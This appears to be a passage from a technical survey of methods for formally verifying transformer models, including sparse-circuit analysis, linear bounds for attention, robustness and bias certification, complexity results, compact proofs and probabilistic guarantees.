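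They wanted to make the models easier to understand. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and channels that still performs the task when every other activation is frozen at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges.

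Weight-sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

The string-closing circuit would be easy to verify on its own. Its attention head's query at the last token is constant, and each key and value depends only on the token at its own position. Ataei's method for fixed queries could therefore compute the head's exact worst case over any list of replacement tokens.

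That would be a proof about the circuit, not the whole model. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the network. A proof for the whole model would have to bound the values arriving through the other 32 on every allowed input. Gao and colleagues instead measured the loss on examples of the task, and they acknowledge that freezing activations at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

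So far, the circuits have been more useful for finding counterexamples. One of them recognises nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the context. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly.

Other researchers have started to prove claims about circuits. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check such claims on a declared set of inputs, but its stated goal is not to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

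### How large the verified transformers are

Exact methods such as mixed-integer programming can verify small attention models, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report that these methods don't scale to dense softmax attention. The published results on larger models come from sound but incomplete verifiers and cover text classifiers with around ten layers or fewer.

These verifiers need linear bounds for the products in the scores. If q and k are between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k. The minimum of q and k is therefore a tighter bound than either alone, but it isn't linear. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write this minimum as q − max(0, q − k) and apply the usual linear bounds for a ReLU. This gives the upper bound (1 − α)q + αk, where they search for a good α between 0 and 1 for each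 product. Splitting this ReLU into its two phases would not make the verification exact, because the ReLU is part of the bound and not of the network.

The tests covered sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and a hidden size of 512, and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The property to verify was that the predicted sentiment stays the same when the embedding of one word moves by a limited distance. On the six-layer models, the method verified distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier verifier could.

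Chen and colleagues verified deeper models, with up to ten layers, that predict from a short description whether a person earns more than $50,000. They first trained the embeddings so that gendered words such as "male" and "female" lie very close together. The verifier then checked whether the prediction stayed the same when every word's embedding varied within a box. A box extending 0.0003 in each direction was large enough to contain the gendered alternatives.

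The verifier certified 90% of 50 sentences for the model with eight layers but only 12% for the model with ten, although both had a test accuracy of 88%. Looser bounds or real bias in the ten-layer model could explain the drop. Running the model on every combination of candidate words would help to distinguish the two, since a sentence with two gendered words and 50 candidates for each has only 2,500 combinations.

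Complexity results make a general exact method unlikely. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the problem of deciding whether some text makes a transformer classifier give a certain output. If texts can be arbitrarily long, the problem is undecidable for a class of models whose heads attend only to the tokens with the highest score. For texts of at most n tokens, it is NP-complete if n is written in unary and NEXP-complete if n is written in binary. With fixed-width arithmetic, which real models use, the problem is decidable for texts of any length but still NEXP-hard.

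### Proofs that use low-rank structure

A proof can also use an explanation of how a model works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers that return the largest of K numbers. These transformers have one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. A bound on accuracy is a weaker guarantee than a proof for every input because it allows some wrong answers.

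With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, checking every input would take about 17 million runs. But in such a model, a 64-by-64 table can list the attention scores between all pairs of numbers. If this table is close to a rank-one matrix in which larger numbers have higher scores, a proof can show, without trying every combination, that the head attends mostly to the largest number. The proof has to bound the effect of the difference between the two matrices, as with a nearly low-rank first layer.

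Proofs that used more knowledge of the mechanism were shorter, and tighter bounds indicated more faithful explanations. The main obstacle was the error that remained outside the part covered by the explanation. If these errors have no known structure, a proof has to assume that they are all in the worst direction at once, and they compound from step to step. The study also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof that deals with how the attended tokens affect the output.

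### Weaker guarantees for full-size models

Some methods work on full-size language models, but they solve a different problem. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to one given prompt has some property. These bounds don't apply to any other prompt, even one that differs by a single word. The program explores possible responses token by token and adds up their probabilities. If the responses known to have the property total 0.6 and those known to lack it total 0.1, the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. In tests on five language models, the program identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier did.

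Randomized smoothing covers changes to the prompt and doesn't need access to the weights. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to synonym substitutions. The method runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the predictions. Its guarantee applies to the combined prediction, not to a single run of the model, and holds with high probability rather than certainty.
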